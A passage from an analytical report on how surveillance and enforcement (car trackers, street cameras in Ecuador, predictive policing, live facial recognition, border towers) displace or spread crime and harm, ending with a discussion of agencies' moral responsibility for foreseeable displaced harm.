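The insurers recorded a theft even if police later found the car, so the first row shows fewer thefts rather than better recovery. The second row shows displacement. For every 100 thefts that LoJack prevented, about 18 more occurred among the same models in states without it. The increase was concentrated in states within 320 km, where the risk of theft for these models rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to people stealing cars for parts. A buyer who needs a Windstar door can't use one from another make,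 so the thieves looked for Windstars elsewhere.

The 18% is well supported. Theft risk had been flat before the scheme, and the increase was the same size when he used the most distant states as a comparison group. Ford's executives told him they wanted to sell more cars rather than reduce theft, so they probably didn't time the scheme to follow theft trends. But the 18% covers only the displacement his data could detect. Thieves stole so many cars of other models that the uncertainty in the third row is larger than the whole gain in the first. The best estimate is that thefts of those cars fell slightly, but the data can't rule out that all 119 prevented thefts moved to them.

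If 18% is about right, the scheme still prevented 97 thefts a year among insured cars. But more than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico happen at gunpoint, so some of the 22 additional thefts were probably armed robberies of people in states outside the scheme.

### What the thief knows

The two results make sense if a thief weighs the risk of each car separately. Suppose a chop shop earns $2,000 from each stolen car and would lose $150,000 if police followed a signal to its door (both figures are invented). If 2% of cars have a hidden tracker, each theft has an expected cost of $3,000 (2% × $150,000), so no car is worth stealing. If the trackers are advertised, thieves skip one car in 50 and steal the others at no extra risk.

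Hidden protection deters people less when they have less to lose. For a joyrider who would lose $10,000 if caught, the same 2% risk adds only $200 to the expected cost of taking any car.

Part of the Mexican scheme was hidden as well. After the first year owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60% did. A thief couldn't tell who had paid. Theft risk was 51% lower in a protected car's first year and 44% lower in its second, so the unprotected 40% kept most of the benefit. (Some thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.)

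Visibility wasn't the only difference between the two countries, so two studies can't isolate its effect. Ford's trackers were in a handful of models whose parts had their own market, while in the United States any make of car could have one. Still, other cases fit the visibility explanation. British car thieves could see which cars had steering locks and took the others. The children on the English buses didn't know which buses had cameras.

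### Cameras on lamp posts

Street cameras are usually easy to see, so they should push crime elsewhere if visibility is what matters. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, since updated) summarises the largest body of evidence, a 2019 review by Piza and colleagues of 76 studies over 40 years. Crime fell by 13% in places with cameras compared with places without them. The fall was 37% in car parks, and there was no significant effect in town centres or on violent crime.

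Fifty of the studies also looked at nearby areas. Six found that crime had moved there (displacement), and 15 found that crime had fallen there too (diffusion of benefits), according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*. The same guide lists a 2017 review by Alexandrie of seven randomised or natural experiments, most of which found neither. That review also found no effect in car parks, where the larger review had found its biggest effect. *The internationalisation of cctv surveillance* (2022), based on 162 evaluations, again reports modest reductions that vary by country.

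Visible protection therefore doesn't always displace crime, possibly because a passer-by can see a camera without knowing how far it reaches or whether anyone is watching. Schemes in which staff watched the footage live cut crime by 15%, while the others had no significant effect. Nobody in the reviews tested how the cameras reduced crime, so this explanation is a guess.

A more recent working paper, *Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025), found considerable displacement. It examined 4,730 police cameras that Ecuador installed between 2012 and 2019, which can see up to 300 metres. It divided the surroundings into 100-metre squares and compared reported property crime at each distance with crime in squares more than 500 metres from any camera.

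| Distance from the camera | Change in reported property crime |
|---|---|
| Same square | −33% |
| Up to 100 m | −27% |
| 100–200 m | −15% |
| 200–300 m | −4% |
| 300–400 m | +10% |
| 400–500 m | +31% |

Crime began to rise almost exactly where the cameras' view ended. A study that looked only 200 metres out, as much of the research on patrols did, would have found crime falling and might have reported a diffusion of benefits. In Medellín and Montevideo, other researchers found that cameras cut crime by about a fifth without displacing it.

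Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez estimate that reported crime in Ecuador fell by a net 12%, or about 5,800 crimes a year. The net effect depends on how many squares lie in the outer bands. Around an isolated camera, about 28 squares lie within 300 metres and about 50 lie between 300 and 500 metres. Multiplying the paper's estimates by those areas gives roughly 0.11 fewer crimes a month within 300 metres and 0.09 more in the outer band, which would cancel most of the reduction. Cameras in cities stand closer together, with less unwatched space between them, and that may be why the national result is better.

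The true benefit could be smaller than 12%. Emergency calls about property crime fell by only 9% in the camera's square, although the locations of those calls are less exact. Some crime may also have moved into the comparison squares, which would exaggerate the cameras' effect.

### Should surveillance be secret?

Secrecy looks like the better policy if hidden protection also benefits other people and visible protection can push crime onto them. The argument is strongest where a detour can be fatal, as at the Arizona border. RAND's results suggest that people crossing there learn where the towers are and walk around them. Sensors hidden across a whole valley would give them no particular place to avoid. Some might then stay home, though others might avoid the entire valley.

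Agencies and buyers still have reasons to prefer visible protection. NBER reports that a LoJack owner and the insurer receive less than 10% of the device's benefit, so too few people buy one. Visible protection gives the buyer more of the benefit, but part of that gain is a loss to people without it. A police force judged on its own district's figures has a similar incentive.

But the only secret about LoJack was which cars had it. Thieves knew that the system existed and roughly where it operated, and it couldn't have deterred them otherwise. A surveillance system that nobody has heard of can help police make arrests, but it won't discourage anyone until word gets out.

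LoJack also intrudes very little on privacy. The owner chooses it, and it transmits only after the owner reports a theft. A hidden street camera films everyone who passes, and a hidden face-recognition camera would compare every face with a list. People who don't know about a camera can't challenge its use or ask for the recording that would clear them. Uncertainty about where the cameras are also affects people who have done nothing wrong. An activist who can't tell which streets the police are watching may avoid them all. This is also a spillover, but a count of thefts wouldn't include it.

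Ecuador's cameras have raised such concerns even though they are in plain view. In *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador*, Flores (2022) interviewed Anaís Córdova, who had researched the system for the digital-rights group Access Now. Córdova said the system had led to persecution of environmental and human rights activists. She also said the cameras had not reduced crime. The later figures on property crime contradict this, but they don't bear on her claim about persecution.

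Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether surveillance works. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026), by a campaign group, argues that technical dependency prevents independent evaluation of the cameras and leaves them without effective oversight. It also says that officials credited the cameras with most of the fall in homicides between 2009 and 2017, although police reforms and social programmes contributed. The claim about evaluation is too strong, since Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez obtained the date and position of every camera. But the agency didn't release the maps of high-crime areas that it used to place the cameras, and it kept no systematic record of them. Without the positions, the researchers could not have measured crime at each distance from the cameras or found the rise beyond 300 metres.

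A government could keep much of the deterrent effect without hiding the whole system. It could publish the area under surveillance, the start date and the rules, vary which cameras are live, and give the exact positions to an independent evaluator. The English bus operator did something similar. The approach may work less well once offenders learn how small the risk is, as British drivers did with the breathalyser.

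## Crime prediction and live facial recognition

Ecuador's cameras left officers to decide what mattered in the footage, but other police software automates part of that decision. Crime-prediction programs select streets for officers to patrol, and live facial recognition picks people out of a crowd for officers to stop. Researchers have tested prediction programs in randomised trials but seldom looked for displacement. Police forces publish counts of faces, alerts and arrests from facial recognition, but there is very little research on its effect on crime.

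### How a forecast directs patrols

PredPol, the best-known prediction program, borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and so does a burglary, partly because burglars go back to streets that worked for them. The program divided a city into squares about 150 metres across. For each square it estimated, in simplified form,

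expected crimes per day = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes, of *θ* × *ω* × e^(−*ωt*)

Here *μ* is the square's usual level of crime, *θ* the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, *ω* how fast that effect fades, and *t* the number of days since the past crime. Suppose one square usually has 0.02 burglaries a day and had one yesterday, while another usually has 0.04 and has had none lately. If *θ* and *ω* are both 0.2 (all these figures are invented), yesterday's burglary adds 0.033, so the first square is at 0.053 and ranks higher. Ten days after the burglary, it adds only 0.005, and the second square ranks higher again. The program listed the highest-ranked squares for each shift, and officers went there when they weren't answering calls.

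### The trials in Los Angeles and Shreveport

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared a crime prediction program with human crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received either the program's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. Two of the researchers had co-founded the company that sold the program.

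The trial measured forecast accuracy (the share of crimes that fell inside the marked squares) and the effect on crime. The program's squares contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's 2.1%. On days with the program's map, more patrol time in the squares was associated with less crime. At the average amount of patrol time, the reduction was 7.4%, or about four crimes a week in a division that had 58. On days with the analyst's map, there was no significant reduction.

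The lottery determined which map officers used, but not how long they stayed in the squares. Officers have more time to patrol on quiet days, so low crime could have led to more patrolling rather than the reverse. The days with the analyst's map provide a partial check, because the same pattern should have appeared then. But a significant result on one set of days and a non-significant result on the other don't prove that the two sets differ.

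The two results are also hard to reconcile. If the squares held under 5% of the division's crime, stopping every crime inside them would have cut the total by less than 5%. Either the policing also reduced crime outside the squares, perhaps on the streets officers drove along to reach them, or the estimated 7.4% fall is too large.

The researchers counted crime across the whole division, so their totals included thefts that moved from a marked square to the next street, but not thefts that moved to another division. The design also could not detect whether thieves put off thefts until a day with the analyst's map, which would have made the program look better than it was.

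*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) reports on a seven-month trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Some police districts, chosen by lottery, received monthly forecasts of property crime for squares 400 feet wide. Property crime fell no more there than in the comparison districts. The researchers offered three explanations: the trial had too few districts to detect a modest effect, the police didn't carry out the plan fully, or the idea doesn't work. The results don't show which is right. Like the Los Angeles trial, this one compared whole districts and had no separate ring of nearby streets. As in Bogotá, crime displaced into the comparison areas would have exaggerated any benefit, so displacement can't explain why the trial found no effect.

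A later trial in Philadelphia did check whether crime moved, at least in time. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, found 31% less property crime than expected in forecast squares where marked police cars patrolled, and 40% less in the eight hours after the cars had left, a diffusion of benefits. But the squares had so few crimes that the results were not statistically significant, and the researchers thought the reductions too small to change a district's total. Unmarked cars sent to the same kind of square had no measurable effect, which suggests that the visible car mattered at least as much as the forecast.

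### What became of prediction software

Kent Police in England used PredPol for about five years and dropped it in 2018. A superintendent told the *Financial Times* that the program was good at predicting where crime would happen, but that it was harder to show that police had used the information to reduce crime. In 2019 the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general could not determine whether the program had reduced crime there. The department stopped using it in April 2020, citing the cost during the pandemic, and Santa Cruz in California banned predictive policing that summer. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, a larger police supplier, took over parts of it.

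The forecasts themselves may have been poor in places. The Markup, a news outlet, checked 23,631 of the 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type. But a square that has a burglary on one night in 200 may still be worth a visit if the average square has one in 2,000. A patrol that scares off a burglar also makes a correct forecast look false. The match rate alone therefore doesn't prove whether the patrols helped.

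The British government is still investing in police AI. In January 2026 it announced a package of £115 million over three years, which includes a national centre, Police.AI, to build, test and approve AI models for policing, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026). The plans also increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50.

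### Faces, alerts and arrests

In live facial recognition, a camera films a street and software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of pictures of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert. An operator compares the two images, and officers nearby decide whether to stop the person.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition more than any other British force. The cameras led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that they scanned more than three million faces in that time and raised ten false alerts. The Home Office, the government department responsible for the police, counts more than 1,300 arrests in London from January 2024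 to September 2025. After winning a court case over the cameras in 2026, the Met put the total above 2,100 in its statement on the judgment.

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met also tried cameras fixed to lamp posts in Croydon, south London. Essex Police, a neighbouring force, publishes the results of each deployment online, and the third row of this table gives the totals for 16 of them. The last row covers a trial by London's railway police that cost £320,000 (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

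| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Essex, 16 deployments | 281,000 | 0 | 44 | about 6,400 |
| London rail trial | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | none |

These error rates are very low, though police have established some more firmly than others. The 16 entries from Essex Police contain 145 alerts, all marked correct, but only 118 successful stops. For the other 27 people, that marking seems to rest on an operator comparing two pictures. In one sentence, the force puts its risk of a false alert at less than 0.2%, or one in 500, and at fewer than one in 57,000 faces. Elsewhere on the page, it reports four false alerts in 108,000 faces, or one in 27,000.

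False alerts may also fall unevenly. Eight of the Met's ten involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The sample is very small, and the Met says the imbalance isn't statistically significant. But if half of the people scanned had been black, chance alone would produce eight or more of the ten about one time in 18, and less often if the share was lower.

### How a tiny error rate can mean many wrong alerts

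A rate per face divides the errors by everyone who walked past. An officer who gets an alert needs to know something else, which is how likely it is that this alert is wrong:

share of alerts that are wrong = (*N* × *f*) / (*N* × *f* + *W* × *h*)

Here *N* is the number of passers-by who aren't on the watchlist, *f* the false-alert rate per face, *W* the number of watchlisted people who pass, and *h* the share of them the software detects. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that Essex uses and measured *h* at 89% and *f* at 0.017% with a watchlist of 18,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

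Suppose 100,000 people pass the camera and the software raises 17 false alerts. If 50 people in the crowd are on the watchlist, the software finds about 44 of them, and 28% of its alerts are wrong. If only ten are, it finds nine, and 66% of its alerts are wrong, even though its error rate is the same. The laboratory found a false-alert rate about a tenth as high with a watchlist of 1,800, but fewer people on a shorter list will walk past.

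*London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) examined the Met's early street trials. Officers stopped 22 people after alerts, and 14 of them were the wrong person. The Met described its error rate as about one in a thousand because it divided its errors by all the faces scanned. British police still treat fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces as the requirement. A force that scanned a million people could meet it and still raise almost 1,000 false alerts.

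The Met's current figures are far better than that. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects, in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*, that most people flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest. If so, there were at least 1,900 alerts, and the ten false ones made up about half a percent. The rail trial had an even lower rate per face, with one false match in more than 500,000 faces, but if that was its only alert, every alert was wrong.

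These counts leave out wanted people whom the cameras missed. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* summarises Yeung and Li's comparison of police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice. In London and Wales, nobody could count the people missed, just as border agencies can't count people who cross undetected.

Researchers can measure how often cameras miss people on a watchlist if they know in advance who is on it. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that University of Cambridge academics sent 188 actors past working police cameras in Chelmsford. The software recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. It recognised black participants more often than others, and four of the six people it misidentified were black, though black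 people made up a quarter of the participants. Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the results and resumed them in April 2026.

### Does crime fall where the cameras are?

The Met's strongest claim about crime comes from Croydon. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls fell 21%. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's lead on the technology, said "the public can see the difference".

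At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests mean the cameras ran for about 101 hours, or a little over 2% of the 182-day pilot. They could have caused the whole fall in crime only if offenders stayed away while the cameras were off, or if the people arrested had been committing much of the area's crime. Either is possible, and 61% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place in Croydon. But the Met also put specialist officers and neighbourhood teams on the street for every operation, and extra officers at a hot spot tend to reduce crime with or without cameras. The Met had also picked Croydon because it was a hot spot, and a place picked after a bad spell often improves anyway.

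The Met's figures include no comparison town and no count for the surrounding area, so they can't show displacement or a diffusion of benefits. The force's own plans assume that offenders may react. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* says that fixed cameras due in the West End by the end of 2026 can be moved to new hot spots when officers notice a change in crime patterns or tactics. If the force tracks these changes to decide where cameras go, it could publish what it finds.

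Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the Met also credits the cameras with part of the fall in murders across the city. Facial recognition may have helped police catch some people who would have gone on to kill, but, as with the fall in border crossings, the citywide total alone doesn't show how much the cameras contributed.

Essex has the closest thing to a proper test of live facial recognition. Three Cambridge studies, carried out between January and June 2025 and published together in March 2026, covered the software's accuracy, the make-up of the watchlists and whether deployments affected crime. Big Brother Watch (2026) says the research found no noticeable impact on crime during or after a deployment. The group opposes the technology and is summarising someone else's work, so its wording deserves some caution. Essex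 Police's own explanation of the research, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), discusses accuracy and fairness at length but doesn't mention the result on crime.

Finding no impact doesn't prove that there was none. Essex had run only 77 deployments by August 2025, spread over a year and several towns, and a few hours with a van might change crime too little for anyone to detect. Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the earlier trials in South Wales couldn't put a figure on the technology's effect on crime prevention either. If crime around the cameras doesn't change, there is no crime to displace. Wanted people might still do their shopping elsewhere, and no published count would record that.

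### Number-plate readers

Automatic number-plate readers photograph every plate and check it against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles, much as facial recognition checks faces. Taylor, Koper and Woods (2012), in *Combating vehicle theft in Arizona*, tested them in Mesa, where a police unit patrolled randomly chosen routes, using readers on some and checking plates by hand on others. The readers checked many times more plates and led to more recovered cars and arrests, but car theft on those routes didn't fall. Officers checking by hand caught fewer thieves, yet theft on their routes was lower for about two weeks afterwards. The researchers also looked for signs that theft had moved elsewhere and found none.

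A randomised trial in two neighbouring parts of Virginia (Lum, Hibdon and colleagues, 2011) likewise found that sending cars with number-plate readers to hot spots didn't reduce crime. Both trials used few readers, so they are weak evidence about the dense networks of fixed cameras that police now have, which could have a larger effect on crime and on the routes thieves choose.

### Why accuracy changes after deployment

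Laboratories and software companies measure accuracy on people who had no reason to react to the system. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, worked out what happens when people do react. In their model, one side publishes a rule *f* that sorts people by their features. A person with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and does so when

*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) > *c*(*x*, *y*)

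that is, when the better classification is worth more than the change costs. In their illustration, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at school. If schools admitted children on that basis, parents would buy books, and the number of books would stop predicting much. The rule that was most accurate on the old data is then no longer the best one. The paper's answer is to choose the rule with the reaction already in mind, which requires the designer to know roughly what a change costs people.

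Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this more generally. A model with settings *θ* produces a world whose data follow a distribution *D*(*θ*), and the fair test of the model is its error in that world:

performative risk = average error of *θ* on data drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The paper proves that a model repeatedly retrained on fresh data will settle down if the world's reaction to it is mild enough. The settings where the model stops changing are called performatively stable. If the reaction is strong, retraining may never settle.

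An example with two invented districts shows both problems. Without patrols, North has 60 burglaries a month and South has 40. Software predicts which district will have more burglaries, and police patrol that district. A patrol halves burglary in its district, but half of the burglaries it prevents there happen in the other district instead.

| Software names and police patrol | North | South | Total |
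|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| North | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| South | 70 | 20 | 90 |

On past data, the software is right to name North as the area with more burglaries. Once police patrol there, South has more, so the forecast is wrong. Retrained on the new figures, the software predicts more in South, police go there, and North has more. The forecast will keep alternating between the two and be wrong every month. The police would do best to always patrol North, which would leave 85 burglaries a month instead of an average of 87.5. But the forecast for North would never come true, so an official who judged the software by its accuracy would tell them to stop.

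Police react to these systems too. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) fed Oakland's drug records to a PredPol-type algorithm and assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever it sent them. The algorithm predicted crime in those places with steadily greater confidence, although the simulated neighbourhoods hadn't changed.

Facial recognition alerts could become less reliable even if the matching stayed just as good. If news of the cameras reduced the number of wanted people in the crowd of 100,000 from 50 to ten, the share of wrong alerts would rise from 28% to 66%, though the software would still get the same score in a laboratory test.

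### The case for counting arrests

The police have a better argument for counting arrests from live facial recognition than from most enforcement. A hot-spot patrol is meant to prevent crimes by people nobody has identified, so an arrest means that prevention failed. A watchlist contains people whom a court or an investigator has asked officers to find. Arresting a man wanted for rape matters to the victim even if burglary doesn't fall, and nobody else takes his place. More than 1,000 of the Met's first 1,400 arrests ended in a charge or caution, which suggests that most weren't trivial mistakes. In Croydon, 37 arrests were for breaking court-imposed conditions, such as those on registered sex offenders.

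Essex Police adds that searching by camera frees officers for other work and is often less intrusive than the alternatives. Since 39% of the offences behind the Croydon arrests took place outside the borough, other areas probably got some of the benefit. A study that counted only Croydon's crime would leave out that benefit.

Critics reply first that the arrests are for less serious crimes than the examples in press releases. Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, says in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police mainly use the cameras to arrest people for theft rather than violent crime. The Met points out that more than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved people linked to violence against women and girls. Both statements can be true. An arrest total can't show how much harm was prevented, because shoplifting and rape each count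 as one arrest.

Yeung and Li raise the harder objection that nobody has systematically tested whether the cameras improve the police's ability to find wanted people. Officers also find them by knocking on doors, or when they stop them for something else. The cameras add the arrests that would never have happened without them, plus the time saved on those that would have happened later. The Met's Croydon examples include a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years over an assault case from 2004, and a man wanted for a rape that took place in November, during the pilot. The cameras almost certainly deserve the credit for finding her. He was the more urgent arrest, but police would already have been looking hard for him, so the cameras may have brought it forward by only a few weeks. Catching such a man a few weeks sooner could matter a great deal, but the figure of 173 doesn't measure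 the time saved.

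## Whether the case for judging by outcomes holds

Border towers, police patrols and car trackers work very differently, but the same few questions seem to matter in every case: who can change their behaviour, how easily, whether they can tell what is being watched, and whether what they do instead causes more harm.

| Case | Who adapts, and how easily | Coverage | Is the alternative more harmful? | What researchers found |
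|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers in the Arizona desert | Migrants, often led by smugglers; giving up is costly and there are other valleys | Partial, visible | Yes, far deadlier | Arrests fell near fixed towers; the desert routes grew deadlier, but the towers' share is unknown |
| Libyan interceptions at sea | Smugglers, quickly; migrants, by trying again or trying Spain | Partial, soon known | Probably, for those who still sail | Fewer attempts, a higher recorded death rate, some movement to Spain |
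| Drug crackdowns in Mexico | Traffickers, easily if another road is nearly as short | Partial, visible | No, killings rose most in the crackdown towns | Drugs moved to the predicted roads |
| Hot spot patrols, mostly in US cities | Thieves, dealers and people who get into fights; many have little reason to move | Partial, visible | Seldom | Nearby crime fell more often than it rose |
| Patrols in Bogotá | Thieves, by walking to another street | Partial, visible | No | No large citywide benefit; some crime probably moved nearby |
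| Hidden car trackers in the US | Thieves, who couldn't tell which cars to avoid | Partial, hidden | No safe car to switch to | Theft fell for cars with and without trackers |
| Advertised car trackers in Mexico | Thieves, by taking the same models in nearby states | Partial, advertised | About the same | About 18 thefts moved for every 100 prevented |
| Police cameras in Ecuador | Thieves, by walking a few hundred metres | Partial, visible | No | Crime fell in view of the cameras, rose beyond it, and fell overall |
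| Live facial recognition in England | Wanted people, by going elsewhere | Partial, mostly visible | Unknown | Hardly studied |

### When harm moves and when benefits spread

Harm tends to move when people have a strong reason to carry on, can tell where monitoring stops and have another option within reach. If that option is more dangerous, total harm can grow. All of this was true of migrants in Arizona. Traffickers in Mexico also had a motive and other roads, but most of the extra deaths happened where the crackdowns were. The benefits of enforcement tend to spread when people can't tell what is protected, as with the hidden trackers, or when an offence depends on one convenient place or a passing quarrel.

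Nine cases that differ in dozens of ways can't prove this, and it is easy to find a pattern once the results are known. A comparison within a single operation is better evidence. In September 1993 the Border Patrol began stationing its agents in plain sight along a 20-mile stretch of the border at El Paso, Texas. According to GAO, researchers who studied the operation for the US Commission on Immigration Reform concluded that it had done more to stop people who crossed from Ciudad Juárez to work or commit crimes in El Paso than to stop people on their way to jobs elsewhere in the United States. Many of the long-distance migrants seemed to have crossed at other points on the border. Both groups faced the same agents in the same months, but someone bound for Chicago could detour to a gap in the line 100 miles away, which was useless to someone who cleaned houses in El Paso.

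### The argument in four premises

The case for judging AI enforcement by outcomes runs like this:

1. People change their behaviour in response to enforcement.
2. The change can move harm elsewhere and can make it larger.
3. Measures of detection can't show whether this has happened.
4. An agency should answer for the total effects of what it deploys.

An agency should therefore carry out outcome evaluations, with a boundary that includes the places people move to.

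The claim that people respond to enforcement has the most support, since migrants, traffickers and car thieves all did. Officials can expect a response but get its details wrong. The planners of the 1994 border strategy expected traffic to shift, but officials told GAO that they had counted on the mountains east of San Diego as a natural barrier and were surprised when people tried to cross them. The evidence is thinnest for the newest systems. Nobody has shown that wanted people avoid face-recognition cameras, though some probably do.

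There is also good evidence that harm can move, but much less that it grows. In the first half of fiscal 1993, the San Diego and El Paso sectors made 68% of all arrests on the Mexican border, and four years later they made 33%. A University of Houston study that GAO cites found no overall increase in migrant deaths along the border between 1993 and 1996, but an increase in remote areas, so on those figures harm had moved without growing. The steep rise in deaths in Arizona came later. Total harm can therefore grow, but the desert is the only case here with strong evidence of it.

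Detection counts can still help reveal displacement when researchers compare many places over time, as RAND's team did with arrests and Dell did with drug seizures. But an agency can't find displacement in the records of its own system alone. Along 517 miles of the Rio Grande in west Texas, the Border Patrol installed its first autonomous tower in spring 2021 and then added fifty more. Big Bend Sentinel's *Number of migrants crossing in the Big Bend drops sharply* (2024) reports that officials mainly credited the towers with a fall in the number of people walking through. A local official who dealt with migrant deaths said those had also dropped dramatically. She and others also pointed to a cartel feud across the river and to asylum rules that drew people towards official crossing points.

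Crossings surged in other sectors at the same time. Many of those people were probably asylum seekers who would never have walked through the Big Bend, but some may have been avoiding the towers, and the towers' records can't show which ones. If the towers reduced deaths in the Big Bend without causing more elsewhere, they saved lives. The Border Patrol would get credit for that in an outcome evaluation but not in a detection score.

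Case studies cannot confirm that an agency *should* answer for total effects, because that is a claim about duty. Answering for them could mean paying compensation or taking the blame, or it could mean finding out what happened and reporting it. The argument for judging by outcomes requires only that the agency have a duty to find out and report, which is much easier to defend.

### Displacement is often small, and deterrence can outweigh it

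Crime near a patrolled corner usually falls in policing studies, so one objection is that there is little reason to make every police force look for harm that probably didn't move. Part of the answer is that counting total harm doesn't assume displacement. The same count picks up diffusion of benefits, which is how Ayres and Levitt found that hidden trackers also protected cars without them. But evaluations cost money, and the objection does justify matching the effort to the risk. Checking the immediate surroundings may be enough for a camera in a car park, where the concern is theft in nearby streets, but not for a chain of towers beside a desert.

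A defender of border towers can also argue that although the towers push some people onto other routes, they lead more people to give up crossing. In the report's opening example, an invented valley where the detour was ten times as deadly, nine people had to stay home to offset each one who took the detour. A fall in crossings as steep as the recent one could achieve that. Anyone who makes this argument has already accepted total harm as the right test and only needs to supply the figures.

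Those figures should include deaths as well as crossings, because in Arizona deaths fell much less than arrests did. Counts of crossings can also mislead because, as GAO noted in 1997, people who find the border hard to cross might make fewer trips and stay longer on each one. Crossings would then fall while the number of people living in the country illegally rose, which is the opposite of what the strategy was meant to do.

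### Harm that comes about through other people's choices

Officials often reply that smugglers and criminals cause the harm. According to Oxford Faculty of Law (2020), EU policymakers seem to think the key to reducing migrant deaths is to end smuggling and enforce the law. Oberman argues in *Who is to blame for migrant deaths?* that governments bear the real moral responsibility.

Lawyers have a principle for such disputes. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes the version by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided the second person intended the harm or recklessly risked it. Suppose a builder leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it off and wrecks a wall. Under this principle,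 the vandal is normally to blame for the wall, not the builder. Bazargan-Forward notes that other philosophers have heavily criticised Hart and Honoré's defence of the principle, and argues that the builder is at least somewhat responsible, because the damage wouldn't have happened without the keys and he could have seen the risk, though the vandal is no less guilty.

*Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* goes further. It compares a man who shoots someone with a man who brings about the same killing through another person's free choice, and argues that the other person's free choice doesn't in itself make the second man less responsible. But both men want the victim dead. An agency that puts up a tower usually wants people to stay at home, so the builder with the bulldozer is the closer comparison.

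The principle fits the killings in Mexico fairly well, since rival traffickers chose to attack, but it fits the deaths in the Arizona desert badly. Chambers calculated that routes around surveillance often require more water than a person can carry. People on those routes die of thirst and heat, not from an attack, so the only free choice that comes between the surveillance tower and a death is the victim's own.

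The US government has cited migrants' choice to cross in its defence. In 1999 lawyers petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights on behalf of Victor Nicolas Sanchez and 354 other Mexicans who had died crossing into California. They blamed the deaths on Operation Gatekeeper, the San Diego part of the 1994 strategy, which they said knowingly channelled people into deadly mountains and desert. According to the Commission's *Victor Nicolas Sanchez et al. v. United States* (2005), the petitioners claimed that arrests in the San Diego sector fell from 531,689 to 283,889 between 1993 and 1997, while arrests in the El Centro sector to the east rose from 27,654 to 226,703 between 1994 and 1998. The government replied that it could not be responsible for the natural landscape or for the illegal acts its agents were trying to prevent, and that each person decided whether to risk the crossing.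 It also said that, by its count, its rescue teams had saved at least four people for every death at the border.

The Commission never decided who was right. It dismissed the petition in 2005 because the petitioners had not first tried the US courts.

Hillier-Smith (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Refugees*, rejects one part of the government's reasoning, arguing that knowingly putting a person in harm's way is doing harm even if the danger was already there. Someone who pushes a man in front of a train isn't excused because the train was already moving. Hillier-Smith uses this argument against European governments that support the return of refugees to Libyan detention centres. The comparison fits that case because someone physically takes the refugees there. It fits a tower less well, because a tower makes the safer route less useful but leaves the person to choose between the worse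 route and going home.

How freely someone chooses a dangerous route depends on what they would face at home. Gerver, Lown and Duell (2022), in *Proportional Immigration Enforcement*, argue that enforcement must not do far more harm than its purpose justifies, and that the limit depends partly on how freely the person moved. A state may discount harm from deserts and seas for someone who left a decent life to earn more and accepted the risk. It has much less excuse if the person is fleeing persecution or starvation, because it knows they have little alternative to the dangerous route. They would still let a state discount some of what smugglers do to people who were forced to flee, such as selling them into slavery, because a refused visa doesn't require anyone to do that.

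None of these writers gives a reason for leaving the harm out of the count. If an agency is only half responsible for a death, an evaluator can still record the death and argue about the agency's share of the responsibility. An official who omits the death because a smuggler was involved has decided that question in private.

### Foreseen danger and intended danger

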